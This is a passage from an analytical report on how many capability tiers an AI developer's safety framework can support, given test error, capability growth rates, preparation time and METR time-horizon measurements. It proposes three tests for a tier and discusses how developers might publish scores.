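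The test misplaces a model in the middle of a 20-point inner tier only if the result is wrong by more than 10 points, which happens about 10% of the time. In a 10-point tier, an error of more than 5 points is enough, and the test misplaces the model about 40% of the time. Most models won't be exactly in the middle. If they are spread evenly across a tier, the test misplaces about 24% of them in the wide tier and 45% in the narrow one. If the developer decides it can tolerate misplacing 10% of models in the middle of a tier, no inner tier should be narrower than 20 points, which allows five tiers on the scale.

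The developer also needs time to build new safeguards, which takes six months. Its models gain 2 points a month, so it needs a warning when the model is still 12 points below the capability threshold. But there is a 5% chance that the test underestimates the model's capability by at least 10 points. To be 95% confident of having six months, the developer should set its alert threshold 12 + 10 = 22 points below the capability threshold.

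Each tier must be at least 22 points wide if the developer wants to avoid starting on the next tier's safeguards before its tests show a model entering the current tier. The top tier needs the same width because models will eventually approach a threshold above it. With this minimum width, there is room for four tiers.

With four equal tiers, the capability thresholds are at 25, 50 and 75, and the alert thresholds are at 3, 28 and 53. The developer therefore has to start preparing for the next tier almost as soon as a model enters the current one. The number of tiers is sensitive to the growth rate.

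| Growth per month | Growth in six months | With 10 points for test error | Minimum tier width | Tiers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 | 16 | 20 (set by test accuracy) | 5 |
| 2 points | 12 | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 points | 18 | 28 | 28 | 3 |
| 4 points | 24 | 34 | 34 | 2 |
| 6 points | 36 | 46 | 46 | 2 |

Faster progress supports fewer tiers, because an extra threshold is little use if the developer can't prepare for it in time. This holds even though people often want more tiers because danger is rising quickly. A developer whose models gain 4 points a month could get back to four tiers by cutting its preparation time to three months. It could also build safeguards for two tiers at once, which removes much of the constraint but costs more.

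Better tests also allow more tiers. At the original growth rate of 2 points a month, halving the test error would allow five tiers, and halving both the error and the preparation time would allow nine. With nine tiers, the developer would almost certainly not have a different response for each one. If it has only three distinct sets of safeguards, it should have three tiers, however good its tests are.

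The example also assumes smooth progress, but capability can jump from one model to the next. If the developer tests only once every six months, a model could gain another 12 points before anyone notices that it has passed the alert threshold. The minimum tier width then rises to 34 points, so only two tiers fit. Testing once a month, including during training, adds only 2 points and leaves room for four tiers.

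### Real test error

Real evaluations can be much less precise than this. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR (2026), the tests use about 230 tasks, and confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it.

Claude Opus 4.6 is an extreme case. METR's central estimate in March 2026 was about 12 hours. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The confidence interval includes parts of both Microsoft's medium tier for autonomy (tasks of a few hours) and its high tier (several days).

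More tests can narrow the uncertainty. METR enlarged its set of tasks by about a third in January 2026 and doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But models soon became too capable for the larger set too, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. These tests therefore could not have reliably measured whether a model had crossed a threshold set at several days of work.

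The analysis adds its own uncertainty. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over seven hours, but barely changed the estimates for most other models. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) points out that results can also change when testers reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Running the same test more times reduces random error but doesn't correct a bad choice of tasks or prompts.

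Test results can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities soon after release. It suggests leaving room for these improvements or treating results as valid only for a limited time. It adds that measurement error matters little until a model gets close to a threshold.

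### Real growth

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. The 90% confidence intervals for the top models extend roughly 3 points either way.

These figures allow a rough real-world version of the invented example. Six months of growth is 7 points and the allowance for error is about 3, so a tier should be at least 10 points wide, or nearly nine months of progress. The record rose from 137 to 162 in the 21 months between September 2024 and June 2026, which is only enough for about two such tiers. The index measures general ability, so it can't place a model in a CBRN or cyber tier. Progress in a single domain can also be much faster, as it was on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises in 2025.

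The growth rate can change. Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record on the index was rising by 6 points a year. A developer that used this rate to plan for six months' warning would have allowed for 3 points of growth. At the new rate, models would have gained those 3 points in less than three months.

Forecasts over a few months are also uncertain. Epoch AI's trend, based on data from the start of September 2026, reaches 170 points at the end of the year, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. A model at the top of that range would be more than five months ahead of the trend. Growth could speed up again if AI does more of the research. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant.

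A fixed number of tiers is therefore hard to defend for long. Developers should repeat the calculation whenever the pace of progress or the time needed to build safeguards changes significantly, and publish the figures they used.

### Three tests for a tier

These arguments lead to three tests, which a developer can apply to each tier in each risk domain.

Crossing the threshold should require **a distinct action**, something the developer did not have to do before. The duty can be small, such as testing more often or starting to build the next safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one developer's scheme that does this well for release decisions. The developer releases low-risk systems with monitoring, restricts systems with an identified risk to authorized users or holds them until more safeguards are in place, and does not deploy high-risk systems. OpenAI's old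 threshold between Low and Medium did not meet this requirement, and Microsoft's current one does not meet it for release decisions. Google's tracked level for CBRN weapons does.

**A measurable boundary.** The tests should usually be able to show which side of the threshold a model is on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers test with a larger sample if a confidence interval overlaps a threshold. If the answer remains unclear, the developer should assume the model has crossed it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

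This test is the easiest to misuse, because a developer could delete a threshold just when it matters most, when its models have become too capable to rule out that they have crossed it. Anthropic's old threshold for replacing junior researchers had become hard to test, but it still had a useful duty attached. When a threshold fails this test, it is usually better to improve the evaluation, move the threshold to something easier to measure, or make the duty light enough to apply when in doubt.

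The developer should have **enough lead time** to finish the safeguards after the first warning and before a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's Critical tier for cyberattack did not meet this condition, because OpenAI had not written its safeguard standard when Astra arrived. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests setting the threshold at "substantial" risk to leave a margin before "severe" risk. This gives the developer more time but restricts some models that would have been safe enough.

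A developer can often repair a tier that fails one of the tests instead of removing it. But if the developer can't think of any action for the tier, it should merge the tier with a neighboring one and report the difference another way.

The smallest number of tiers that passes all three tests is two, separated by one threshold, as at Amazon. Each further threshold is worth adding if it also passes all three, so the right number of tiers can differ between risk domains at the same company.

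### Few tiers and published scores

A developer can report differences within a tier by publishing the test scores, much as the Swiss avalanche institute publishes sub-levels. The framework can then keep its rules simple by using few tiers, and careful readers still get the extra detail, which Blackwell's theorem shows can't hurt them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing ranked categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

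Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to produce a score. Testers give a model tasks of increasing difficulty, plot its success rate, and find the difficulty at which the rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. Irregular concedes that a single number loses some nuance but notes that decisions often require one.

The chosen success rate can change a model's measured time horizon a great deal. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only a little over one hour at 80%, near the bottom of Microsoft's medium tier. A company could pick whichever figure looked better, so it should publish time horizons for at least two success rates, with confidence intervals and the relevant capability threshold on the same scale.

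Published scores have other weaknesses. Tests become less informative over time, and a company that replaces them can't compare new scores with old ones unless it runs both versions on the same model. When results would help attackers or competitors, the company can give the full figures to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish a less detailed version.

Outsiders also need enough evidence to judge the company's interpretation. METR, for example, faulted the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research. Publishing more pages or numbers doesn't help them if the underlying evidence is weak.

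The most serious weakness is that a score doesn't oblige anyone to act. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes to fix this by making safeguards scale with a continuous score. The score multiplies a model's effective training compute by a factor for its autonomy and a factor for its reach, each between 0 and 1, and takes account of uncertainty. No model could then become much more dangerous without facing stricter requirements.

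But the autonomy factor is relative to the most autonomous system in the industry so far. If a competitor released a system twice as autonomous, an existing model's factor and score would both halve, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Also, while a company can monitor 10% more conversations, many other safeguards, such as a system for isolating a model from the internet, have to be installed whole.

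A simpler fix is to require action when the score rises by a set amount. In the invented example, the developer could promise to review its preparations whenever a model scored at least 12 points above the last one it had fully assessed, even if both were in the same tier. This would catch some escalation within a tier without adding another threshold. It would also cause some false alarms, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. If the errors were independent, a model that had not improved would trigger a review about 8% of the time. Running both models on the same tasks should make false alarms less frequent, and an unnecessary review does fairly little harm.
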